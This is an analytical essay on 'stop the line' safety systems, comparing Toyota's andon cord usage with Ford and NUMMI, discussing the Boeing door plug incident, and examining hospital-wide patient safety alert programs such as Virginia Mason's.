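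Workers may have good reasons not to pull the andon cord. In most companies that the Lean Enterprise Institute's writer had seen install andon, operators had given up pulling the cord because help came slowly. Under Flinchbaugh's design, a department doesn't go home until it has built its quota for the day, so the team that stops the line may have to stay late to make up the cars, even though the company gets most of the benefit of a caught defect.

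A junior worker also risks embarrassment or a harsh word if she turns out to be wrong, which C doesn't include. The nurse with the scan should ask for a one-minute pause even if the chance that something is wrong is only one in 2,000. If she fears looking foolish and speaks only when she is more likely right than wrong, she is waiting for a probability a thousand times higher than the one that justifies the pause.

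## How often factory workers use the cord, and why some leave it alone

The best-known figures on use of the andon cord come from 2007. In the BBC article that describes Laura Wilshire and the seatbelt, Schifferes reported that workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. He attributed Ford's low figure to generations of mistrust between the shop floor and management. Ford can't have had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota, so most of the gap must have another cause. But Schifferes doesn't explain who counted the pulls or what the counts included, and other counts from Toyota plants are very different.

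### Pulls per worker

Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites a figure of 5,000 pulls a day from the Georgetown plant's virtual tour. The plant was building about 2,000 vehicles a day, so workers pulled the cord about two and a half times per vehicle. The BBC's figure, spread over five days, is one pull for every five vehicles. In a 1995 Harvard Business School case about Georgetown, Kazuhiro Mishina wrote that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls ended in a stop.

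The counts are easier to compare as pulls per worker, but that requires estimating the number of workers. Miller gives a cycle time of 55 seconds, at which one line would build about 1,050 vehicles in two eight-hour shifts. A plant that builds 2,000 in that time probably has two lines. Flinchbaugh puts a typical assembly plant at 250 to 500 workstations. If each Georgetown line has that many, with one worker at each per shift, then 1,000 to 2,000 people work on the lines each day. The Dearborn figures in the table are based on the same assumptions, but with a single line.

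| Count | As reported | Pulls per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mishina, Georgetown | nearly 12 per worker per shift | nearly 12 a shift |
| Virtual tour, Georgetown | 5,000 a day | 2.5 to 5 a shift |
| BBC, Georgetown | 2,000 a week | one every 2.5 to 5 shifts |
| BBC, Dearborn | 2 a week | one every 1,250 to 2,500 shifts |

On these assumptions, a Dearborn worker pulled the cord about once every five to ten years.

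The BBC's Georgetown figure is probably too low for the whole plant. Flinchbaugh's estimate, which he took from Mishina's case, is one stop for every 550 jobs. If a job takes 55 seconds, that is about one stop per worker per shift, which agrees with Mishina's own statement about stops, though the two aren't independent. A plant with two lines would have roughly 1,000 to 2,000 stops a day, but the BBC's figure allows for only 400 pulls. Either Georgetown had improved greatly by 2007 or the BBC's number covered only part of the plant.

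Mishina's count seems the best guide to an ordinary worker's shift, though it is also the oldest. He was studying how the plant ran, while the other two counts are mentioned in passing and one of them is secondhand. Even the lowest Toyota rate is about 500 times Dearborn's. Some of that gap could come from a difference in what a cord pull meant. If Dearborn's cord stopped the line at once, workers there may have kept it for emergencies and called for help in some other way.

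Toyota and General Motors (GM) opened a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), in Fremont, California, in 1984. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports an estimate by Gary Convis, who ran manufacturing there, of about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. The number of pulls seems low compared with Georgetown's, perhaps because Convis meant only the last part of the line. The stoppage time fits the other evidence better. At Flinchbaugh's stop rate, a 33-station segment would stop for about 26 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

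New production lines stop far more often. *Individual Involvement and Intervention in Quality Improvement Programmes* (Everett and Sohal, 1991) draws on examples from Australian manufacturing. According to Psych Safety's summary, the article's only figures come from one eight-hour shift in a car body shop during the launch of a new model in 1985. The line stopped 51 times for an average of 4.5 minutes, a total of 3 hours and 50 minutes, or nearly half the shift. A launch exposes faults in parts, tools and instructions all at once, so these figures don't represent an ordinary day. They do give managers an idea of the disruption they may have to tolerate at the start. Everett and Sohal found it difficult to attribute specific savings to andon.

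Fewer pulls can be a good sign. Convis treated a gradual fall in pulls and stoppage time as the measure of NUMMI's progress on quality. Miller cites Taiichi Ohno's remark that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad. A manager can tell which by comparing the number of pulls with the number of defects that inspectors and customers find later. If both are falling, the work is probably getting better, but if pulls fall while the repair area stays full, workers are letting problems go by.

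### Ford's truck plant at Dearborn

Ford worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before its Dearborn plant opened, according to an account Jeffrey Liker gave Mark Graban, who added it to Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Ford also created team leaders and trained them in problem-solving so that someone could respond quickly when a worker pulled the cord.

Ford's finance department then pointed to Kentucky Truck, a plant that built the same F-series trucks without team leaders. Finance would compare the two plants' output and quality, and if team leaders didn't prove their value, Ford would eliminate the role. Lean Blog reports that the role was eliminated.

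The comparison probably favored Kentucky Truck, though it was fair to ask what the team leaders were worth. A team leader's wages appear in the accounts from the first day, while the savings depend on problems not coming back. A plant that starts using andon can also expect more downtime at first, as Flinchbaugh explains, so Dearborn would have looked worst when finance was watching most closely. Workers who knew the team leaders might soon be gone also had less reason to get into the habit of calling them.

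Liker thinks Ford's effort was real but failed because of the older culture. He points to the history between workers and management, and to the seniority system, under which workers with more years of service could take jobs from others. He told Graban that the BBC was right about the mistrust but hadn't asked why more than once. He believes the Dearborn approach would have worked with time and the right conditions, but admits he can't prove it.

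Neither Liker nor the BBC says when Dearborn lost its team leaders, so it's unclear whether workers ignored the cord while help was still available or only afterwards. Mistrust would be the better explanation if help was still available, but if it had gone, workers may have ignored the cord because they noticed that nobody came.

It is also uncertain whether Ford has improved since. In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Graban reports that most of the former Ford people he contacted said employees stopped hiding problems under Alan Mulally, chief executive from 2006 to 2014, but that much of that improvement has since been lost. A former coach said one prize-winning Ford plant had all the tools and training, but the message was still to keep the line running and fix the trucks in the repair bays. Almost all of these people left Ford between 2003 and 2008,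 so, as Graban acknowledges, they know about most of the Mulally years and everything after them only from outside. They may also have heard the story from one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

### NUMMI and the former GM workforce

NUMMI is the main evidence that workers can accept the cord despite a long history of mistrust, such as may have built up at Ford over generations. Toyota ran NUMMI in a factory that GM had closed in 1982, when more than 700 grievances were unresolved and about a quarter of the workers were absent on a typical day. According to *Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996), by late 1985 more than 95 percent of NUMMI's assembly workers had worked at the factory for GM.

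Shook, who joined Toyota in 1983 to help train NUMMI's staff, describes the decision to give these workers a cord in *How to Change a Culture* (2010). Some GM colleagues asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota answered, "No, we intend to give them the obligation to stop it." The obligation helps a junior worker, who might otherwise have to justify stopping the line. She can reply that she was doing her job, and the person who let the defect pass has to explain instead.

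Along with the obligation, management promised that a team leader would reach any worker with a problem within her job cycle, about a minute. Shook notes that this was a large promise to make to about two thousand workers. He credits it with changing the plant's culture, because what workers learned each time they pulled the cord changed their attitudes.

By 1986 NUMMI's productivity was almost twice GM-Fremont's in its best years and 40 percent above the average for the big American carmakers, and its quality was among the best in the industry. Workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years. Shook says NUMMI did this with exactly the same workers, which is close to true. Applicants went through three days of interviews and tests, but NUMMI rejected few of them and rehired the entire union hierarchy.

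NUMMI's success can't be credited to the cord alone, because the company changed the car, the training, the job design and the relationship with the union at the same time. Its workers had also just seen the effects of a plant closure. Joel Smith, a union representative, told Adler that seven or eight people had killed themselves after losing their jobs at Fremont. Workers who had been through that may have been willing to try almost anything to keep the plant open.

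NUMMI also promised to treat layoffs as a last resort. It had to honor that promise in 1987 and 1988, when sales were poor and it cut production several times, leaving several hundred workers with nothing to do. Its contract said it would reduce operating hours and managers' bonuses before laying anyone off. This probably made workers more willing to pull the cord, because they had less reason to fear losing their jobs if they exposed a badly designed one.

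Shook contrasts NUMMI with another plant near Detroit, where in early 1995 he watched a worker fit the wrong part to a car. An automated process was down that day, and the worker was using a substitute method. The worker noticed his mistake, but the car had already left his station, and he had no cord and no team leader nearby. To correct one part, he would have had to walk about 30 paces to a red button that stopped the entire line at once, halting work for hundreds of people. The button would also have brought a supervisor, who would probably have reprimanded him. He did nothing, and Shook believes nobody else ever found out.

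NUMMI had trouble keeping its promise. Bob Silva, a team leader in the union's minority caucus, told Adler that group leaders had begun running over and immediately pulling the cord again to keep the line moving. Sometimes they left without asking what the problem was, so nobody had checked the concern and the stop wasn't honored. Silva guessed that senior managers were behind this, because people higher up calculated who was causing the downtime.

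Adler wrote in 1992 that later interviews suggested the problem had been temporary. In his 1996 chapter, he wrote that group leaders would sometimes do this under production pressure, and he no longer described it as temporary. It seems most likely that the practice returned when the schedule was tight. If so, even a plant with an active union and under Toyota's direct management couldn't ensure that every stop was honored when it was behind on production.

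### Fear, futility and overload

The Detroit worker avoided stopping the line because he expected trouble if he spoke up. The people Silva described could call for help safely enough but learned that it made no difference. Graban calls this second problem futility. He thinks people go quiet more often because nothing happened after repeated reports than because they are afraid.

Fear is hard to measure because people who are afraid of their supervisor have a reason not to tell an investigator. Everett and Sohal argued from their launch day that operators who feared retaliation would not collectively stop a line 51 times in one shift for genuine reasons. That is plausible, but managers expect stops during a launch, and the same operators might have been more reluctant to pull the cord a year later. Everett and Sohal most often traced under-use of andon to managers' failure to follow up.

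Toyota itself doesn't seem to have removed blame altogether. When NUMMI's future supervisors finished training at Toyota's Takaoka plant, they told Shook's team that they most wanted to take home the ability to solve problems without looking for someone to blame. They said people back home asked "five whos" instead of Toyota's "five whys", the practice of asking why repeatedly until the root cause is found. But Shook adds that the Takaoka trainers would loudly call out a person who kept making the same mistake. A worker who could safely report a first mistake might therefore have hesitated to report the same one again.

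Managers also keep quiet about problems. Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota manager at NUMMI, had six young GM managers working for him who answered "no problem" whenever he asked how things were going, because they didn't want him looking into their difficulties. He eventually lost his temper and told them that having no problem was a problem, since a manager's job was to see problems. If these six had been in charge of a line with a cord, they would have had a reason to prefer that nobody pulled it.

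Even when workers are willing to pull the cord, help may come too slowly. Ballé (2017), in *Will a real andon system bring the factory to a full stop?*, describes this problem in most of the companies he has seen install andon, where requests from the floor quickly overwhelm the local managers. Pulling the cord then feels futile to the worker, even though the managers may care a great deal.

These causes should show up differently in a plant's records. If workers are afraid, the number of pulls is likely to be low from the first week. If the plant is overloaded, the number starts high and falls only after response times have grown. If leaders arrive promptly but fix nothing, response times stay short while workers at the same stations keep reporting the same fault, until they stop reporting it. None of these writers has tested this with plant data, but a manager could check it without asking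 anyone to admit to being afraid.

The remedies differ too. Reassuring workers that nobody will punish them does little for a plant with too few team leaders, and hiring more leaders won't help if the leaders shout. The electronics company in Ballé's example, which had let its machines make about ten faulty parts in a row before stopping, dealt with overload by starting small. The maintenance team said that stopping at every defect would bring the plant to a halt, so the director in charge of the change had them set just three machines to do so and work on nothing else for a week. They fixed the obvious faults first and then the harder ones, until the three machines ran at their normal pace. The team then moved on to the next three and eventually covered the whole hall. Ballé says that quality improved spectacularly and the machines ran for more of the time.

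He admits that this is harder to do with people, since it's awkward to explain why three workers should get a quick response and the rest should wait. A plant could perhaps avoid this problem by introducing the cord one line segment at a time. In *Why won't operators use andons?* (Ballé, 2016), a reader whose operators rarely pressed their new button asked for advice, and Ballé asked whether the company had tried to see it as a tool for the operators. If the button mainly gives the quality department better information, workers who press it are taking a risk for somebody else's benefit.

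### The labor critique

Some critics think andon causes problems when it works as Toyota intends. The American labor writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter argued this in *Choosing Sides: Unions and the Team Concept* (1988) and called Toyota's system "management by stress".

Parker and Slaughter argued that managers under Toyota's system take an andon board with every light green as a sign of slack. If nobody is falling behind, the line could run faster or with fewer people, so management speeds it up or removes a worker until some stations call for help. It then fixes those stations and tightens the system again. On this view, management's ideal is a line where workers can only just keep up, and pulling the cord shows management where that limit is. Leaving the cord alone invites a faster line, but a worker who often pulls it shows everyone that she can't cope.

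Adler's evidence supports parts of this. GM-Fremont designed its jobs to fill about 45 seconds of every 60, and in practice it was not uncommon for workers to be busy for only 35. At NUMMI, the norm was about 57 seconds. Everyone Adler spoke to agreed that they worked harder at NUMMI than they had for GM. Carlos Romero, who worked in assembly, said that if he told management he had spare seconds, they would take them away and make him work harder. Adler also describes the pressure of working with so little stock between departments that small disturbances stopped the whole line. In 1994, after a spike in injuries, California's workplace safety agency issued NUMMI two citations it classed as serious.

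Parker and Slaughter's critique also offers another explanation for Georgetown's 2,000 pulls a week, which the BBC credited to the workers' care. If most of the pulls come from workers who are running late, as on the Toyota lines that Ballé watched, many may reflect jobs with almost no spare time. A plant that gave workers more time could then have fewer pulls and no less trust.

Defenders can point out that every NUMMI worker Adler interviewed, including the critics, preferred the plant to GM-Fremont. The critics mostly objected to how managers applied the system. In the plant's own surveys, the share of workers satisfied with their job and environment rose from 65 percent in 1985 to 90 percent in 1991 and 1993. One worker told Adler that he worked harder than before but went home less tired, because the work was steady and he no longer had to rush to earn a break. Adler adds that the board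 exposed managers as well as workers, since anyone could see whether a leader had come, and a strong union could act on that information.

This is a serious reply, but the evidence behind it has limits. GM-Fremont was one of GM's worst plants, so preferring NUMMI to it wasn't high praise. The company ran the satisfaction survey. Adler spoke to only 16 people and showed most of the interviews to management before publishing them, although management asked for no changes. He was careful to include dissenters and says he can't be sure he heard every view.

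Both sides accept that the cord reveals an overloaded job, but they disagree about what management does next. If the team leader finds that a job takes 62 seconds in a 60-second cycle, she can protect the worker by moving part of it to another station. Lamar Huntzinger, who also worked in NUMMI's assembly department, said that when he complained of an overloaded job, managers told him he would get used to it. In that case the cord only records that he is late. The critique seems right that the company is tempted to take every second saved in a job, because that time is worth money, and only a rule, a union or an unusually patient manager prevents it. The critique is less convincing when it blames the cord itself, because workers at GM-Fremont had no such signal and nobody wanted to go back.

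### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is little recent evidence from inside car plants. In August 2026 Graban wrote on Lean Blog that he had read roughly sixty anonymous employee reviews of Ford plants in Louisville, Kansas City and Wayne, Michigan, most from the previous two years. An assembly worker in Louisville wrote in December 2025 that only numbers mattered and that the line didn't stop. In June 2026 a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan wrote that the plant would do whatever it took to keep the line running.

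These reviews are weak evidence, as Graban says. Nobody has verified that the reviewers held the jobs they describe, people with a grievance may be more likely to write, and most of the comments are about pay, shifts, heat and supervisors. The word "andon" never appears in the Ford reviews. The reviews aren't enough to establish how often anyone stops the line, or whether Ford is worse than other companies. Graban found similar complaints about BMW and Mercedes-Benz plants in the United States.

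Two of the older reviews are useful mainly because they suggest why workers might leave the cord alone. A worker at BMW's plant in South Carolina wrote in 2020 that missing the daily number meant massive overtime, and so advised against stopping the line for anything. That fits the daily quota in Flinchbaugh's design. In 2019 an employee of Hino Motors in West Virginia wrote that team leaders were usually covering a station and weren't really available to help. If that was accurate, the problem Harada warned managers about existed at what was then a Toyota subsidiary.

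Graban thinks some things have changed. In the mid-1990s, he was an engineer at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, when a worker told him she wanted to stop the line for quality checks but management wouldn't let her. A new manager, Larry Spiegel, whom GM had sent to NUMMI to learn Toyota's methods, told the plant's 800 employees that the era of blaming workers was over. Within a few years, Graban saw the plant rise from among the worst to the top quartile, though he doesn't say what the ranking measured. He suspects such gains fade once the person behind them leaves. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, seems to agree about his own company. He told *The Detroit News* in July 2026 that over forty years he had watched Ford fall in and out of love with quality about four times.

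### The Boeing door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. All 177 people on board survived, eight with minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place had been missing since the plane left the factory.

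The board's final report, from 2025, traces the missing bolts to a repair. The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, with faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had people at Renton to correct such defects, but the rivets went unrepaired for more than two weeks while other work on the aircraft continued. In September 2023 Boeing workers opened the plug so that Spirit's crew could reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, which would have prompted someone to refit the bolts and an inspector to check them, but nobody created one. A crew then closed the plug without the bolts so that the aircraft could be moved outside.

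One member of the door team told investigators that the plant was trying to put out too much product, and that people make mistakes when they work too fast. Another complained that fuselages arrived with defects every day. The only team member who had opened a door plug before was on vacation when this one had to be opened. The board found that Boeing had failed to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process consistently, and it didn't blame the individual workers. It also found that ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had contributed.

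The board's account doesn't mention a worker who tried to stop the aircraft over the missing bolts and was refused. A cord might not have helped the people who closed the plug, because without the record they had no reason to suspect anything was wrong. The better opportunity to stop the line came earlier, when everybody involved knew about the rivets. Boeing uses the term "traveled work" for a job that moves down the line with an unfinished aircraft. A plant that followed Toyota's rule would have held the fuselage until someone fixed the rivets, and whoever opened the plug would have been more likely to close it properly as part of the same job.

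Boeing has since tried to reduce traveled work. Its 2024 safety and quality plan added training for mechanics and inspectors and set conditions that a 737 must meet before it moves to the next stage of assembly. These conditions work somewhat like Toyota's fixed position, since an unfinished job should now hold the aircraft in place. Boeing also began inspecting fuselages at Spirit's Wichita factory before they shipped, and it bought most of Spirit's business in December 2025. The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month after the accident and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Holding aircraft in place will become more expensive for Boeing as production rises, because each one that waits will delay more of the aircraft behind it.

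## Hospital-wide alert systems that any employee can trigger

In a hospital, a person has to stop the work, because there is no conveyor that halts automatically when a call for help goes unanswered. That person often outranks the employee who is concerned. A hospital-wide alert system therefore has to both collect concerns and get someone to act on them in time to help the patient. The best-known example is the Patient Safety Alert system at Virginia Mason in Seattle. There is plenty of evidence that staff there report problems, but much less about how often they stop work.

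### From the call to the closed alert

Every Virginia Mason employee has the authority and the duty to call an alert. New staff learn this on their first day, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. For example, Brenda Simon, who works in human resources, called an alert about a loose strip of tape on a stair and found it fixed the next day.

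Cathie Furman, the senior vice president for quality, explains in *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) that an employee who sees a danger must first halt any activity that could cause the patient further harm, then report the danger through a 24-hour hotline or online. The halt therefore doesn't depend on anyone answering the phone. But this works best when the employee is doing the task herself. A nurse can decline to give a drug, whereas a porter worried about what a surgeon is doing can only ask him to stop.

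Five patient safety specialists share the hotline, with at least one available at all hours. The specialist grades each alert by color.

| Color | What it covers | Time allowed to resolve it | Share of alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Serious harm or the risk of it, including wrong-site surgery, security threats and disruptive behavior | 24 hours | about 1% |
| Orange | Less severe problems, often involving several departments | 72 hours | about 8% |
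| Yellow | Slips and hazards that don't immediately threaten life | one week | about 91% |

For a red alert, the specialist contacts a senior executive, or the administrator on call after business hours. The executive goes to the scene, works with the relevant supervisor, such as the chief of surgery, and decides whether to remove the people involved from work, temporarily or permanently.

Sending executives is almost the reverse of Toyota's arrangement, in which the first person to arrive is a team leader who can't discipline anyone. *Transforming Health Care* reports that Gary Kaplan, Virginia Mason's chief executive, wanted executives to respond because that would show staff the hospital was serious. He asked everyone on the executive committee to promise to drop what they were doing when a call came. Using executives probably also helps because a nurse's own supervisor may not be able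 to order a physician to stop. But it can be slow, since an executive may be in another building or asleep at home, and the caller has to hold up the work until the executive responds.

In the early years, only "significant" events counted as alerts, but an executive who thought a call didn't qualify couldn't dismiss it alone. The disagreement went to Furman and, if she was unsure, to Kaplan. This process led to long arguments about what counted as an alert. One doctor asked whether he was supposed to call one whenever a patient got an infection after surgery on a dirty wound. Furman says these arguments took time away from fixing the problem.

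Virginia Mason ended most of these arguments in February 2005. It abolished its separate incident reports, which had often sat on a shelf for months, and began to treat every event involving a patient's safety or well-being as an alert. Executives no longer had to decide whether a concern was significant enough to count as an alert, though they could still dispute its color.

Neither account gives a general rule for when care may resume, but it seems to depend on the danger. A treatment held up for a missing test can go ahead once the patient has had the test, but the alert stays open until the hospital has dealt with the cause. Since January 2007 the responsible executive has had to present every red alert to a committee of the hospital's board, and nobody can close the alert until the board agrees. Furman says the board sometimes rejects the executive's plan because it isn't convinced the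 plan will keep the same thing from happening to another patient. Board members receive monthly updates on open cases, so some red alerts evidently stay open for much longer than a day. The 24-hour limit probably applies to removing the immediate danger, not to fully fixing the cause.

### The chemotherapy nurse

One case did more than any other to persuade Virginia Mason's staff that the hospital would back them. A nurse was about to start a patient's chemotherapy when she noticed that the patient hadn't had an echocardiogram, which checks the heart, or given a urine sample, both of which the protocol required. She told the physician, expecting him to order the tests, but he became annoyed and told her to begin. When she mentioned the protocol, he again told her to begin.

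She phoned Dr. Jacobs, the chief of cancer services, instead. Jacobs thanked her and told the physician that she was right. The physician then called the nurse and berated her for challenging and reporting him. She phoned Jacobs again, and he called a Patient Safety Alert about the physician's conduct. According to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*, the hospital put the physician on administrative leave while it investigated, and he temporarily lost his right to admit patients.

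The nurse held back the drug, a senior colleague checked her concern, and the hospital took the physician off duty for trying to punish her. Senior executives also thanked her in person, and the story spread quickly through the hospital. It probably did more for other nurses' confidence than a written promise could, because they saw the hospital act against a physician over his treatment of a nurse.

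Virginia Mason Institute tells what seems to be the same story differently. In its version, from 2005, a nurse asks a physician to stop a procedure, he refuses, and she calls an alert. A leader orders him to stop. When the physician berates her, she calls a second alert, and the leader takes him off duty. The institute cites *Transforming Health Care* as its source, but in the book Jacobs, not the nurse, calls the only alert, after the treatment has stopped.

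The difference matters for judging the system. If the book is right, the nurse could keep the chemotherapy from starting because she controlled the drug and a senior physician supported her. The alert protected her afterwards. She was also following a written protocol, so Jacobs could see at once that she was right. He would have found it harder to back a nurse who only felt that the patient looked too weak for treatment.

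### Two cases in which nobody called in time

From the fall of 2002, Virginia Mason's staff had the authority to stop the line, but they didn't always use it. In 2003 Daniel Hanson, a physician at the hospital, prescribed 25 milligrams a day of atenolol, a drug that slows the heart, for a frail elderly patient. The pharmacist misread his handwriting as 75. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure dropped dangerously, and he died soon afterwards. He was already very ill, but the error contributed.

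Hanson had also written "QD" for "daily", an abbreviation that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had warned could be misread. The hospital's investigation concluded that the ward clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped the line when they saw it. That seems fair for the abbreviation, but expecting them to catch the dose would be asking a lot. When Hanson showed the order to a meeting of physicians, about half read the number as 25 and the rest as 75, and someone who confidently read 75 would not have thought to question it.

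In November 2004, a patient, Mary McClinton, came in for a procedure on a brain aneurysm. The contrast dye and an antiseptic were both clear and stood in identical containers. A technician put the antiseptic in a syringe labeled as dye, and the radiologist injected it. The radiologist called an alert as soon as McClinton woke in severe pain, but she died 19 days later.

This time, according to Dr. Bob Caplan, a Virginia Mason physician, some staff had looked at the setup in the radiology suite beforehand and wondered whether it was safe, but they didn't say so. More generally, staff gave reasons for not reporting problems that reflected both fear and a sense of futility, as in factories. They expected colleagues to shun them, they had reported problems before and seen nothing happen, and reporting took too long.

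After McClinton's death, the hospital replaced its 13 major goals for 2005 with one, safety. It tied executives' pay to measurable improvements. It also began to use antiseptic on swab sticks, so nobody could draw it into a syringe. The swab stick is the most reliable of these changes because it works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

### What the alert counts include

According to Furman and Caplan's 2007 article on the system in *The Joint Commission Journal on Quality and Patient Safety*, alerts rose from an average of 3 a month in 2002 to 285 a month in 2006. Staff had made 6,112 reports by December 2006, 44 percent of them from nurses and 8 percent from physicians. Virginia Mason Institute reports that staff called the 50,000th alert in September 2014 and that the average had reached 879 a month by the end of that year.

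Part of the early rise comes from the change of definition in February 2005, after which problems that would once have produced an incident report produced an alert. If 1 percent of alerts were red in 2006, that was about three a month, the same as the monthly total for all alerts in 2002. This suggests that much of the 95-fold increase came from minor problems that the hospital had previously recorded as incident reports. It doesn't prove that serious reports stayed flat, because the book doesn't date its percentages and some orange alerts would also have counted as significant in 2002.

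The later growth, from 285 a month to 879, is harder to explain this way, because the definition was already as broad as it could be. Staff probably became more willing to report. The hospital also encouraged them by promoting a goal of 1,000 alerts a month at meetings and on its internal website. Such a target helps people get into the habit of reporting, but it also rewards departments for reporting trivial problems.

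According to Transforming Health Care, informal surveys at the start of 2004 suggested that a third of employees had already reported an alert, but this doesn't fit the alert counts. The hospital had about 5,000 employees, so a third would be roughly 1,700. If staff called 285 alerts a month throughout 2006, only about 2,700 of the 6,112 came before that year, and many of those must date from after the change of definition. Survey respondents may have counted old incident reports, or several of them may have been involved in the same alert.

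The alert is more like an incident report with a fast response than an andon cord. Even in 2014, the hospital received only about one alert per employee every five or six months, far below the lowest estimate of cord pulls at Toyota's Georgetown plant. Nurses presumably ask for help about as often as car workers do, but they ask the colleague beside them, and nobody counts those requests.

Most alerts are also reports rather than halts. Furman's examples of yellow alerts are an outdated tuna sandwich and elevators that don't work properly. There were about nine red alerts a month at the 2014 rate, if 1 percent were still red, but the number of halts could be higher or lower because the colors indicate severity, not whether anyone stopped working. A red alert may concern a fall that has already injured the patient, which leaves nothing to halt, and a yellow alert may follow a real pause, such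 as when someone holds back a doubtful blood sample for five minutes.

A halt protects the patient in the room, while a collection of reports can reveal a problem that no single employee would see. Virginia Mason learned from its alerts that drugs to prevent blood clots were among the most frequent causes of trouble, and in 2009 it started a program to make their use safer. After a patient received a colored wristband meaning "do not resuscitate" instead of the one for drug allergies, the hospital traced the mistake to a nurse's color blindness and added words to the wristbands. Judging an alert system only by the number of halts would miss this benefit, though counting every report as a stopped line would greatly overestimate how often junior staff interrupt dangerous work.

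### Safety culture and liability claims

Virginia Mason credits the alerts with a better safety culture and fewer legal claims. The alerts may have had both effects, but the evidence is before-and-after figures from one organization, which also has an institute that publicizes its methods.

The culture figures are the weaker of the two. Participation in the hospital's safety survey rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 88 percent in 2013. That year, 80 percent of those who answered the question agreed that staff speak up freely when they see something that may harm a patient. The institute gives no earlier figure for that question, though one from 2004 might not help much, since so few staff took the survey. The hospital also switched to a different survey in 2005, so the two participation rates come from different questionnaires.

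For comparison with the 80 percent, a 411-bed hospital in Maine ranked second to last for safety culture among nine organizations in its network in 2019. Somewhat more than a quarter of its staff said they wouldn't speak up freely, which leaves up to three quarters who might. The questions and scoring may have differed, but a lead of a few points over such a hospital is not very impressive for a famous safety program.

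Transforming Health Care reports that Virginia Mason's spending on professional liability insurance fell by 26 percent from 2007 to 2008 and by another 12 percent the year after, a total of about 35 percent. It adds that other providers in the area were paying more over the same period but doesn't give their figures. Virginia Mason Institute reports that liability claims fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015.

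The large increase in reports didn't lead to a rise in claims, although some staff had feared that a written record of every mistake would give patients' lawyers evidence. Washington State reduces this risk by giving documents from an approved quality program extra protection in court, which hospitals elsewhere may not have.

It is much harder to show that the alerts caused the fall, because the hospital was changing many other things at the same time, including its goals, its executives' pay and the way it treated patients after an error. It began disclosing errors, apologizing and paying patients' additional costs. Furman says that only one in eight harmed patients sued, and that those who did generally wanted an apology and an assurance that the error wouldn't happen to anyone else. If an apology persuades half of the patients who would have sued not to, claims fall by half even though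 the hospital has harmed just as many people. Alerts may have helped the hospital quickly identify the patients it owed an apology, but that would be a benefit of reporting, not of stopping the line.

The May 2005 starting point may also exaggerate the change. It was only six months after McClinton's death, and local newspapers were writing about the hospital's safety record. If that publicity led other patients to make claims, some of the later decline would have happened anyway.

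The system's cost seems modest. Before it began, the hospital had six claims managers and three nurse reviewers. By 2007 it had three claims managers and five safety specialists, one fewer person in total. These figures leave out the executives' time, which is probably the larger expense.

Little information is available from more recent years. Virginia Mason merged with Franciscan Health in January 2021, forming a group of 11 hospitals. In *Washington health system scores high in safety and quality*, Charleen Tachibana, then in charge of quality at the group, said it was introducing the Toyota approach, including the alerts, in all of them. The article lists several safety awards but doesn't give the number of alerts, so it can't show whether staff used them at the hospitals that hadn't spent 20 years developing the practice.

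### Who answers at other hospitals, and how fast

Other hospitals have adopted the phrase "stop the line" for quite different arrangements. The most useful way to compare them is by who has to respond and how soon, because the caller has to hold up the work until someone responds.

| Program | Who responds | Target | Reported use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia Mason Institute | Safety specialist, then an executive for red alerts | Resolve within 24 hours, 72 hours or a week | 879 alerts a month in 2014 |
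| PeaceHealth | Nursing supervisor, then a trained responder | 10 minutes, then 90 minutes | none given |
| Hospital in Maine | House manager, joined in office hours by an administrator and a safety facilitator | 10 minutes | 95 calls by February 2021 |
| Kaiser radiology, South San Francisco | The technologist, then the unit's own team | At once, with a later review | more than 250 forms in about a year |
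| Brigham and Women's Faulkner | The person giving the care | At once | none given |

PeaceHealth, which runs ten medical centers in the Northwest, began a pilot of its Safety STOP in January 2018. A nursing supervisor must respond within 10 minutes, and a trained responder must reach the site within 90 minutes, according to PeaceHealth's *A highlight of my career*. Nearly 100 employees have trained as responders alongside their usual jobs. One of them, Galen Banghart, got his first call just after 3 a.m. on a Sunday. An intensive care unit in Vancouver, Washington, had only one tool for central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a patient's blood, instead of the full kit. Banghart interviewed the staff, recorded what had happened, and left the decisions to the hospital's leaders.

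This design assigns the urgent response to someone already in the building, so the investigator can take longer without putting the patient at risk. Virginia Mason's executive has to handle both the urgent response and the investigation, but also has more power over a physician who refuses to stop.

PeaceHealth also keeps Safety STOPs separate from ordinary reports. Its *Interprofessional Caregiver or Student Orientation Handbook* (2025) tells staff to report any safety incident, anonymously if they like, and to call a Safety STOP for the 29 serious "never events" on a national list or when violence at work injures an employee. Reserving the fast response for serious cases makes the 10-minute target more realistic. But many of the events on the list, such as a death from a medication error, have already happened by the time anyone can call. In those cases a Safety STOP can still preserve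 the evidence and protect the next patient.

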